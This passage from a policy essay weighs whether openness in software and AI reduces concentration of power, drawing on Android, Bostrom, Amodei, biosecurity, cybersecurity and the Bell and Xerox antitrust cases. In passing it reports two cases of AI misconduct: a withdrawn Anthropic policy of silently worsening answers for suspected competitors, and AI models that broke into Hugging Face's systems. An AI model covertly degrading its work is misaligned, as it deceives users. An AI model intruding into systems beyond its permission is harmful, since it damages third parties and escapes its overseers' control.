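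The rule applies to certified devices, which come with Google's services. F-Droid, a store for free software, estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, 2026). Owners can still install an unregistered developer's app from a computer with a programmer's tool or by changing a setting on the phone. According to Simons, the steps for changing the setting include confirming that nobody is pressuring the owner, restarting the phone and waiting 24 hours. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 20 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

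Google's reason is security. It says it found over 90 times more malware from sources outside the Play Store than on it, and the waiting period is meant to stop fraudsters from rushing people into installing something. Users can opt out through the setting, so the campaign Keep Android Open overstates the case when it says Google will block every app whose developer hasn't registered with it, "with no opt-out". But few people are likely to go through a day-long procedure for one app, so an independent developer who refuses to register will probably lose most potential users. The right to read and copy Android's code doesn't help the developer reach them, because the obstacle is on their phones.

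### What open AI still depends on

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West apply the same reasoning to AI in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They grant that the most open systems are useful because outsiders can examine, reuse and build on them. They call openness necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient, because of everything else a large AI system requires. They later published a version of the argument in *Nature* as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*.

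The most obvious requirement for building a model is compute. Projects usually rent their chips from large technology companies, even when they publish everything they can. A good open dataset takes careful, expensive work to build and document. Developers also need people to label data and rate a model's answers, as well as engineers to train it. Releasing a finished model doesn't give anyone else these resources, and the original developer keeps control of the many decisions about what the model should learn.

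The cost of running a model for large numbers of people, and of reaching them at all, could also matter a lot, as the Android case suggests. A company whose assistant comes with the phone, the browser or the office software has an advantage that a rival with identical weights would lack.

Widder and colleagues argue that openness can even strengthen the largest firms. A company that releases a popular tool influences how others build AI, benefits from volunteers' improvements, and can cite the release when it asks lawmakers to exempt open systems from regulation. They note that some of the loudest calls for such exemptions came from the companies that open AI was supposed to threaten.

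They wrote in 2023 that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could build and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. That claim has held up less well than their others. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released models close to the best, and *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* says that open models have substantially lowered barriers to entry. The two views differ partly because they concern different businesses. As the NTIA expected, free models help companies that build applications much more than companies that want to train a leading model.

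Azoulay and colleagues come to a similar conclusion by applying Teece's framework directly. They ask whether AI companies can stop their knowledge from leaking, and whether a newcomer needs specialised infrastructure that established firms can ration. They expect an industry with only a few large competitors unless something changes. MIT Sloan, summarising their work, writes that openness by itself "does not dissolve monopolies".

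### Knowledge that flows one way

Public research can help a leader stay ahead. A company with more compute than anyone else can read every published paper, test the promising ideas at a scale no university can match, and keep the results secret. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, observes that AI began with a tradition of open publication and that openness is becoming the exception.

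In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the data company Databricks, complains that the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs can hardly get access to the systems built on them. This is too strong if access means use, since a university can pay for a commercial model like any other customer. It is fairer about research, which requires looking inside a model or training one of similar size. Konwinski also cites an Anthropic policy that could have silently worsened its model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competitor. The company withdrew the policy after criticism in 2026.

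Copyleft was designed to stop this kind of one-way flow in software, but it relies on copyright, which covers a program's text and not the ideas in a research paper. If a company learns a training method from a paper, no licence can require it to publish what it discovers next.

This complicates the earlier calculation based on Buterin's argument, in which diffusion steadily shrinks a lead. A lead shrinks when knowledge moves from the leader to its followers. Knowledge that reaches everyone equally leaves the gap about where it was, and if the leader can make better use of it, the gap grows. In AI, knowledge doesn't flow only to the leader, since employees change jobs and rivals can distil a closed model from its outputs. But a policy that only asks universities to publish more would do little to speed up the flow from leaders to followers.

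### Remedies aimed at the scarce assets

If control follows scarcity, the remedy is to act on whatever is scarce. The AI Now Institute calls openness a tool and not a cure, and wants much stronger antitrust enforcement alongside it. The Android case shows what enforcement can do and how long it takes. The Commission dated some of the abuses to 2011 and opened its proceedings in 2015, but there was no final judgment until 2026.

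Separating lines of business would go further, by barring the owner of a scarce asset from competing with the firms that depend on it. A cloud company, for example, might have to choose between renting out computing power and selling its own AI models. In 1956, the United States combined such a rule with forced openness in a settlement that confined the Bell telephone company largely to telephone service and made it license its patents. Azoulay and colleagues mention milder versions, such as dividing up complementary assets or giving competitors shared access to them. Teece's work suggests that separation can also discourage investment, because owning the assets that will make an invention profitable is often why a company invests in it.

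Governments could also increase the supply of the scarce asset. The AI Now Institute asks them to fund public compute, open datasets and university research, especially for uses that private companies neglect, and to require recipients of public money to publish under open licences. Konwinski proposes a research commons, a shared institution where scientists from many universities and companies would have enough compute, staff and money to work on frontier models. Governments, philanthropists and businesses would pay for it. He cites the internet as a precedent because its designers kept the basic protocols open even though large telecommunications and computing firms had strong reasons to want a closed system.

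Protocols are a favourable comparison because they cost almost nothing to copy once written. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and the commons would have to raise that much again for each generation. He concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards methods those companies overlook. Public compute would make researchers less dependent on AI developers, but unless governments also develop their own chips and data centres, much of the money will go to the few companies that already supply them.

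### Whether a monopoly that has moved is weaker

Defenders of openness can accept all this and still argue that a monopoly may be weaker after it moves. Buyers in the two-part example were better off with one monopolist than with two. The owner of the remaining scarce part also relies on independent firms to make everything else, and those firms keep whatever knowledge has become public if they stop working with the owner.

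The history of the PC supports much of this reply. Clone makers drove down costs, and the processing power of a high-end machine rose about a hundredfold while nobody controlled the design. The failure of the PS/2 is especially good evidence, because IBM used patents to try to close an open standard and its competitors were able to ignore the attempt.

In the same years, however, the PC overwhelmed competition from Apple, Atari, Commodore and others whose machines worked differently, as Communications of the ACM recounts. Buyers could choose from many more makers but fewer kinds of computer. Microsoft controlled only one component, the operating system, but its control lasted longer than IBM's control of the design. Market power clearly fell in hardware and probably rose in operating systems. No figures here show whether buyers paid more or less overall as a result.

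Android gives the reply less support. Phone makers did get a capable operating system without having to write one, and they compete to sell phones that run it. In China, where most of Google's services are unavailable, manufacturers run their own versions of Android with their own app stores, so the open code is enough for a fork where it doesn't have to compete with Google's complementary assets. Elsewhere, forks have remained marginal. The Commission ordered Google in 2018 to stop obstructing them in Europe, but going by F-Droid's estimate, fewer than one in twenty Android devices outside China lacked Google's certification eight years later. Google's obstruction was evidently not the only obstacle, and the most likely other one is phone buyers' attachment to the Play Store.

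Android still leaves users freer than a fully closed system would. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, notes that iPhone owners have never really had the freedom to install whatever they like from any source. Android owners still have it, but the process is now slower. However, the new rules apply to every certified device running Android 7 or later, including phones people bought years ago, and Google introduced them without closing any of the code.

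## The case against opening the most capable AI models

Teece and the critics of open AI doubt that free knowledge gives followers enough power to challenge a leader. Other critics fear that opening the most capable AI models would give some people far too much power. They object to openness when one user could cause deaths on a huge scale, but mostly accept it when the worst that can happen is a failed business or a broken tractor.

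### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade.

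The default condition has three features, which serve as the argument's premises:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept such a discovery secret, because he would have had to tell his colleagues about it to persuade them to stop publishing. Bostrom considers it lucky that a bomb actually takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make.

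The danger depends on how many people can use a technology and what fraction of them would want to use it to cause destruction. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to and could not be deterred. The table below assumes one in a million for every group.

| Who can use the technology | Expected number of attackers |
|---|---|
| 10,000 specialists | 0.01 |
| 10 million people with some training | 10 |
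| 8 billion people | 8,000 |

Open knowledge can move a technology down this table. Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of people with destructive motives would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. By the same reasoning, a rule that keeps a dangerous tool from half its potential users achieves little, but one that keeps it from 99.9% of them could achieve a lot. This may be why people who hold this view aren't satisfied with minor obstacles to downloading a model.

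Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't put much faith in secrecy, since others would rediscover whatever one group hid. One of his milder proposals, which resembles a closed AI model, is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. But he thinks general protection would require constant surveillance of everyone and global governance strong enough to bind states.

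### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

In an earlier paper, Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), considers what would happen if AI developers published their code, algorithms and ideas. He separates the control problem, how to make an AI system do what its designers intend, from the political problem, how to ensure that whoever it empowers uses it for the common good. His argument about control has four steps:

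1. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them stay close to the leader.
2. When rivals are close, a leader that slows down loses its lead.
3. Making advanced AI safe may require slowing down. The safety work might take six months after the rest of the system is finished, for example, or the safe version might run a hundred times slower.
4. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that one will go ahead without safeguards.

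Bostrom grants that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. But it also makes the world less likely to end up with a single authority able to settle its largest disputes, and he thinks the lack of one could be catastrophic if attack turns out to be easier than defence. He doubts that a large number of AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same open code might share the same flaw. He calls his conclusions tentative, favours openness about safety techniques and goals, and expects almost any kind of openness to do good in the near term.

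Later events support the second step but weaken its connection to openness. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They were worried about competitive pressure, even though most of the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Closed development has evidently not given those companies much room to slow down, though they do have some. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August.

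### What Amodei asks for

Anthropic published a statement instead of signing Nvidia's letter. In it, Amodei says the company has never advocated banning open-weight models, and he describes two fears that call for different policies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that both start from his expectation that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

His main fear, of authoritarian governments with superior AI, concerns China above all and has nothing to do with open weights.

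Amodei's secondary fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He says open weights potentially raise the risk because it is very difficult to put guardrails on an open model or monitor its use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights after release. But he thinks banning American businesses from using open models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

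He asks for three measures:

- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. This addresses his main fear directly. It also makes it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.
- **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** He wants to deter operations that let Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
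- **Mandatory safety testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei wants the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and he mentions research that might make open models safer. He says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might, because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

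If a model fails a safety test, a company that keeps the weights private can still offer it as a service, with filters, monitoring for misuse and the ability to suspend users. An open developer loses most of those options once other people have the weights, so failure would probably mean not releasing them. A rule that formally treats open and closed models alike could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without banning open weights as a category.

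Testing also does little to address the main fear, because a government training a secret model for its army would not submit it for testing. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules by default, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and by August 2026 its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn cites. It was also preparing to go public. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, accuses the company of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. He thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize", and he expects mandatory testing to create long queues for approval.

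Amodei acknowledges that a ban on Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but says this "has never been my goal". In August he added that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, for example by exempting companies with low revenue or low training costs. Like the sceptics, he also said that open models only partly reduce the concentration of economic power, because people still need compute to train and run them.

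The exemptions are a reasonable answer for small companies. They don't cover Anthropic's closest open-weight rivals, such as Moonshot, whose models are presumably capable enough to need testing and whose access to chips Amodei wants to restrict. His proposals would probably help Anthropic commercially even if he makes them purely for safety. As with the companies that signed Nvidia's letter, this commercial interest is a reason to examine the factual claim behind the policy, which is that attackers may gain more than defenders from capable open models.

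### Attack and defence in biology

A software company can send a fix to millions of machines at once, but a health service has to obtain vaccine doses and inject people one at a time. Amodei fears that attackers could turn a virus into a weapon much faster than a health service could vaccinate the public. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, as evidence that defence takes years even when it goes well.

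There is some evidence that AI can help with part of an attack. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes a White House briefing in spring 2023 by Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. He brought test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. This shows that a chatbot could by then point an expert towards dangerous materials, but not whether someone without his training could have assembled them.

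In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise that an attacker must also obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and have the tacit skill to use it. Defenders can intervene at each stage by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. These precautions work whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or none. They would be much less useful if Amodei is right that widely available materials could suffice, or if AI could teach laboratory skills that people now acquire only through practice.

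Buterin hopes that better defences will make speed less important. He imagines a future epidemic in which cheap sensors detect the virus in the air, buildings filter it out, and people wear masks or stay at home when a test is positive. An epidemic shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If that figure starts at 3, filters that halve transmission reduce it to 1.5, and masks and tests that prevent 40% of the remaining infections reduce it to 0.9, so the outbreak dies out without a vaccine. If it starts at 6, the same measures reduce it only to 1.8, and the outbreak keeps growing. Such defences could stop many viruses but might fail against one designed to spread easily. They also have to be in place before the attack.

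### Attack and defence in computer security

In cybersecurity, the historical record is better for defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years automated tools have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. Fuzzers, for example, feed a program many unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download such tools, yet they became central to defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. Still, in the early years of internet attacks, teenagers brought down leading online shops and search engines, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies at real risk.

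The attack on Hugging Face shows why access also matters to defenders. When closed models refused to help, the company turned to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Constellation Research's *Anthropic* identifies the model as GLM 5.2. The attackers were closed models, so keeping the weights private had not prevented the attack.

AI's offensive abilities have also grown quickly. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, said that the best models then gave bad actors only negligible advantages. A year later, Kahn reports, OpenAI said that its Astra model, which it had not yet released, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's own safety framework. The commentary's reassurance is therefore out of date, although OpenAI's assessment covers what the model can do, not how much damage attackers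 would do against prepared defenders.

If a developer gives such a model to trusted defenders first, the defenders can look for flaws before attackers have anything similar. Kapoor and Narayanan think this head start lasts a few months at most, because open models follow closely behind closed ones. That may be long enough for a browser maker to find and fix a flaw, but probably not for a hospital to replace old equipment. The head start would help even less in biology if defence there takes years. A temporary restriction is therefore most useful against cyberattacks, although Amodei's strongest argument concerns biology. A restriction that guards against biological attacks might have to last for years and bind every capable developer in the world, which is far more demanding than delaying a release.

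### The case for building defences first

In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8% or 9%. He also worried that attempts to prevent such an outcome could create a totalitarian world government. His alternative is d/acc (decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration). It means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters, openly published vaccine designs and more secure software, without relying on a central authority to use them well.

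Buterin would accept some restrictions. He would make users, developers and deployers of AI liable for harm it causes. Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation each week. The signatures would work for every chip or none, so the bodies could not exempt an ally from a shutdown. This is a striking concession from an advocate of decentralisation, because it would create a central switch for the scarcest asset in AI.

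A weakness of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme, and one that Teece's work would predict, is that small groups may still depend on large manufacturers. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Households can use solar panels independently, for example, but only large organisations can manufacture them. Similarly, a town that can read a vaccine's design may still depend on a distant factory to produce it.

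In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations would be hard to enforce because knowledge of how to build it is already widespread. Like the Nvidia letter's signatories, they warn of single points of failure, adding that one leak of a model's weights could defeat the policy. Only researchers at the favoured companies would have the access needed to study the safety of the most capable models.

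They recommend measures that would help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They treat promoting open model releases separately, because it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now they would promote such releases cautiously and be ready to change course. Their disagreement with Bostrom is thus partly about how capable AI will become.

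Resilience is also harder to achieve politically than restriction, because protecting every hospital and power grid takes money and cooperation from thousands of organisations, while a government can restrict a few companies with one decision. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record at this kind of work. If governments don't build the defences, the argument that society can safely absorb open models is much weaker.

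The *AI Frontiers* commentary is more concerned about dependence. It argues that if open models must stay behind the frontier, workers and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few companies and will be unable to inspect or adapt it. The commentary concedes that users can undo an open model's safeguards, sometimes very easily, and that a release may be irreversible. It would still permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce in a way that has fewer drawbacks. It would also require independent evaluation before release if necessary. Amodei proposes something similar, so the main disagreement is about what should happen when the test results are uncertain. In that case, the commentary would let the developer make and document the decision.

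### How both policies could concentrate power

If an open technology contributed to a disaster, people might demand much tighter control. Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He imagines a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that covering the whole world, at about $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1% of global output. Buterin similarly fears that where attack is easier than defence, someone may take power as a protector and never give it up. People who value openness as a check on power therefore have their own reason to stop catastrophic capabilities from spreading.

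Restricting models, however, concentrates power immediately. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. No government could have withdrawn a downloaded model in the same way. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reports that the restriction helped prompt the British government to assess how losing access to the best American models would affect the country's economy and security.

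Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions to grow. If capable open models keep appearing, a government that wants to contain their abilities must control more releases, then API access, and perhaps research. Bostrom accepts that his remedies are dangerous, because better surveillance could help despots survive a rebellion, and a world government captured by a harmful ideology might end political progress.

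Neither kind of escalation is inevitable. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a wave of terrorism after the invention of dynamite led to more surveillance by the FBI. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a US senator proposed making it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet, but the law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that repeated attacks may do more than a single attack to expand state power permanently.

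### What evidence could settle the dispute

In biology, researchers could run controlled trials with harmless tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. They would give some untrained volunteers a capable model without safeguards and others only the internet, then compare how many finished. Separate exercises could measure how often suppliers catch suspicious orders and how quickly health services could protect most of the population. The case for keeping such models closed would be strong if the model helped many volunteers succeed, suppliers missed most suspicious orders and protection took years. Resilience would look like the better policy if screening reliably stopped attackers or if the volunteers with the model did no better than the others.

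In computer security, researchers could measure how quickly attackers exploit newly discovered flaws, and how quickly different organisations fix them, before and after the release of a capable open model. They would also need to know whether the attackers had used open models, closed models or neither, but Narayanan and Kapoor say there is a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. If hospitals and small agencies fixed flaws faster after a release and suffered fewer successful attacks, that would support the Nvidia letter. If large technology companies became safer while everyone else became easier to attack, that would support at least delaying release.

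Tests of an open model should cover versions without its safeguards, since an attacker would use those. A result that suggests the model is safe is also harder to rely on than it would be for a closed model, because people can retrain an open model or combine it with better tools years later. Testers would therefore need a wider margin of safety than for a model its developer can still withdraw.

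## Does spreading technical knowledge reduce concentration?

Economists have studied several cases where outsiders gained the use of technical knowledge that one company had controlled. Most of these studies count patents, because patent offices have kept good records for well over a century and historical market shares are much harder to reconstruct. But patents measure invention, and outsiders can invent a great deal with a monopolist's knowledge without taking any of its customers.

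### The patents Bell had to license

The best-documented case is Bell's 1956 settlement with the US government. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes Bell as a group of companies under AT&T that supplied one another. Its operating companies owned or controlled 85% of US local telephone facilities and 98% of long-distance facilities. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, another part of the group, which therefore made more than 90% of American telecommunications equipment.

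The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell's laboratories for military research, successfully lobbied to keep the group together. The settlement, known as a consent decree, let Bell keep Western Electric but confined the group to telecommunications. It also required Bell to license its 7,820 existing patents, 1.3% of all US patents in force, free of charge to almost anyone who applied. Anyone could already read these patents, so the decree is better evidence about permission to use knowledge than about disclosure.

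Inventors who build on a patent have to cite it even if the licence costs nothing, so Watzinger and colleagues used citations to count follow-on inventions. They matched 4,533 Bell patents issued before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Other companies cited the two groups at almost the same rate until 1954. They began to cite Bell's patents more in 1955, when news of the likely terms was getting out. Between 1955 and 1960 the average Bell patent received 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 it would have received without the decree. If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the decree led to roughly 940 extra citations.

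Individual inventors and young companies with few patents accounted for most of the increase. Together they cited Bell's patents 32% more than expected. For everyone else the increase was 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. Before the decree, Bell preferred to exchange licences with other patent owners, and newcomers had little to offer.

The decree provides a way to check whether something else made Bell's technologies more popular in 1955. It excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse from free licensing because they already had an agreement with Bell, and these companies did not start citing Bell's patents more. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, apparently an earlier draft of the same study, puts the increase in citations at 7%. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again find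 a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

About 42% of the freed patents were in telecommunications, yet almost none of the extra citations came from that field. A company that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone had hardly anyone to sell it to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The Carterfone ruling limited Bell's power to refuse, but only in 1968. During the settlement talks, the Justice Department's Stanley Barnes had called a milder licensing plan "only good window dressing", because Western Electric was already too far ahead.

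Defenders of openness can point out that free use of Bell's knowledge helped newcomers most, as they would predict, and that Bell kept inventing. Its patent output was only slightly below what Watzinger and colleagues would have expected without the decree. They attribute this partly to regulation, which let Bell earn a set return on what it spent, so an unregulated company might have cut back more. Sceptics can point out that free knowledge did not increase competition in the one industry Bell dominated. The success in other industries was also partly due to separation, since the decree barred Bell from entering the newcomers' markets.

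The study didn't measure concentration inside or outside telecommunications. Bell had no dominant position to lose outside the industry. The closest to a direct assessment within it came from a congressional subcommittee, which concluded in 1959 that the decree had left the equipment monopoly in place.

### Teaching people to make transistors

Bell's laboratories invented the transistor in 1947. While the lawsuit was still running, Bell's managers didn't want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices, so in 1952 they began licensing the transistor to anyone on standard terms. More than 100 representatives of 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on how to make it, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. Thirty companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance.

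Watzinger and colleagues estimate that citations to transistor-related patents rose by 52%, about three times as much as for Bell's patents overall. They warn against taking the figure at face value, because no ordinary patent is a fair comparison for the transistor. The timing is more informative. Citations rose in 1953, soon after standard licensing began, and did not jump again in 1956, when the royalty fell to zero. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger conclude in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* that standard terms mattered more than the price. The symposium may also have mattered, since it passed on practical knowledge that patents leave out, but the citation data can't separate its effect from that of the licences.

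Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to start. If he was right, Bell's openness affected market structure mainly by helping to create an industry that Bell did not control.

### Why Xerox lost its market

In 1972 Xerox had about 95% of the American market for copiers that used ordinary paper. It held more than 2,000 patents, refused to license them to competitors, and sued IBM and Litton when they brought out copiers of their own. The FTC charged it with monopolisation, and in 1975 Xerox agreed to license all its copier patents. Each licensee could use three patents for free and would pay at most 1.5% of its revenue for the rest.

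Mamrak (2023), in *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation*, reports that between 1972 and 1977 Xerox's share of net new placements (machines newly sold or leased, minus those returned) fell from almost 100% to less than 20%. Prices fell by more than 30%, and over a dozen other companies entered the market.

These figures measure concentration, but they overstate what licensing achieved. IBM introduced its copier in 1970 and Litton in 1972, so competition had begun before the order. The settlement also ended Xerox's infringement suits and a discount for its largest customers. A company's share of new placements falls much faster than its share of all the machines in offices. There is also no copier industry without the order to compare with this one.

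Mamrak's own analysis does have a comparison group. He compared patenting in narrow fields of technology where Xerox had to license a large share of the patents with patenting in related fields where it had to license few or none. The order led to about 160 additional patent applications a year by other companies, an increase of 1.4% in the affected fields. Many of those fields covered products besides copiers, so the percentage increase in copier technology itself was probably much larger.

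The beneficiaries were almost the opposite of those in Bell's case. Established Japanese companies with experience in copiers accounted for nearly all the extra patents, and start-ups gained nothing measurable. Firms such as Canon and Ricoh used the technology to make small, cheap desktop machines, which most American producers had neglected.

Patents were the main thing keeping competitors away from Xerox's customers, whereas the customers for Bell's equipment were its own operating companies. This explanation fits what happened when the government broke up the Bell System in the 1980s. According to ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), the newly independent local companies were free to buy equipment from Bell's competitors and did so. Patenting by Bell's laboratories fell by about 100 patents a year, but according to the article, the break-up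 strongly increased innovation in American telecommunications overall.

### A model of leaders and followers

Bell and Xerox were unusual companies under unusual orders. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2019), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates ask whether the spread of knowledge also affects concentration across a whole economy. They list ten trends in the United States since about 1980 and look for a common cause. Among these trends, a few firms have come to account for more of the sales in many industries, price mark-ups have grown and fewer new firms have started.

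Their model economy consists of many product lines, each with two established firms. The more productive firm takes the whole market by setting its price equal to its rival's cost. Every ordinary innovation multiplies a firm's productivity by the same factor, *λ*. A leader that is *m* innovations ahead therefore produces *λ^m* times as much per worker as its rival, and:

mark-up over cost = *λ^m* − 1

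profit as a share of sales, before research costs = 1 − 1/*λ^m*

If each innovation raised productivity by 5% (a figure chosen only for illustration), a longer lead would have these effects:

| Innovations ahead | Mark-up over cost | Profit as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 28% | 22% |
| 10 | 63% | 39% |

A follower can catch up through its own research or by learning from the leader. Learning happens at random, at an average rate *δ* per year, and closes the entire gap at once. A leader that faced no other threat would keep its lead for an average of 25 years if *δ* were 4%, or 50 years if it were 2%.

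When *δ* falls, leads grow longer, and firms react in ways that lengthen them further. Followers who are far behind see little chance of overtaking the leader, so they spend less on research, and fewer newcomers try to enter. The leader faces less competition and also does less research, so productivity grows more slowly even though profits are high. The earlier calculation based on Buterin's argument left out these reactions.

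Diffusion can also be too fast in this model, because leading firms invest less if followers will copy them immediately. But with the parameter values that Akcigit and Ates chose to fit the United States, faster diffusion made people better off.

They chose those values so that the model reproduced the main features of the American economy before 1980, which they treated as a steady state. They then varied four things that could have shifted power towards leaders between 1980 and 2010: corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market, and *δ*. They first changed each one separately to see which of the ten trends it could produce. Then they changed all four together so that the model followed the economy's actual path, and calculated how much each had contributed.

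Slower diffusion explained at least half of every trend and more than 70% of most. The other three causes rarely explained more than 10%. Akcigit and Ates also tested lower interest rates, less productive research and weaker bargaining power for workers, and found that each pushed at least one trend in the wrong direction.

These percentages come from the 2019 working paper. Akcigit and Ates (2023) describe the same approach in the *Journal of Political Economy* version, *What Happened to US Business Dynamism?*, which uses a calibrated model to compare several possible causes. In a related article, *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, Akcigit and Ates (2021) say more cautiously that slower diffusion "could be a significant driver" of the trends.

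Nobody observed *δ* falling. Akcigit and Ates inferred that it fell because this would account for the trends, but a cause missing from their model might also account for them. They also show that patents have become more concentrated among the firms that already own the most, which is some direct evidence that leaders are restricting what others can use.

A fall in *δ* could also have little to do with secrecy or patents. Akcigit and Ates mention tacit knowledge and large private collections of data among the possible reasons, and followers can't easily reproduce either. If those are the main obstacles, publishing more patents and papers would do little to speed up diffusion.

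### ITIF's objections

*Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape*, a later report by Akcigit, Ates and Chikis (2023), puts more of the blame on market leaders that hoard patents. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a research institute in Washington, published a rebuttal of this report, *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism*. Several of the rebuttal's points also apply to the model.

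ITIF's most important objection is that there may be little increase in concentration to explain. Between 2002 and 2017, the four largest firms' share of an average American industry rose only from 34.3% to 35.3%. This calculation uses the Census Bureau's narrowest industry definitions, which separate furniture shops from electronics shops, for example. Only 35 of 851 industries counted as highly concentrated. However, the figures start in 2002, about two decades after the trends that Akcigit and Ates study began, so they leave out the 1980s and 1990s. An average over hundreds of industries can also hide large changes in a few.

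ITIF says the evidence shows correlation, not causation. This is a fair criticism of the patent data. It also partly applies to the model, which includes a causal mechanism, because that mechanism was fitted to the trends rather than observed directly.

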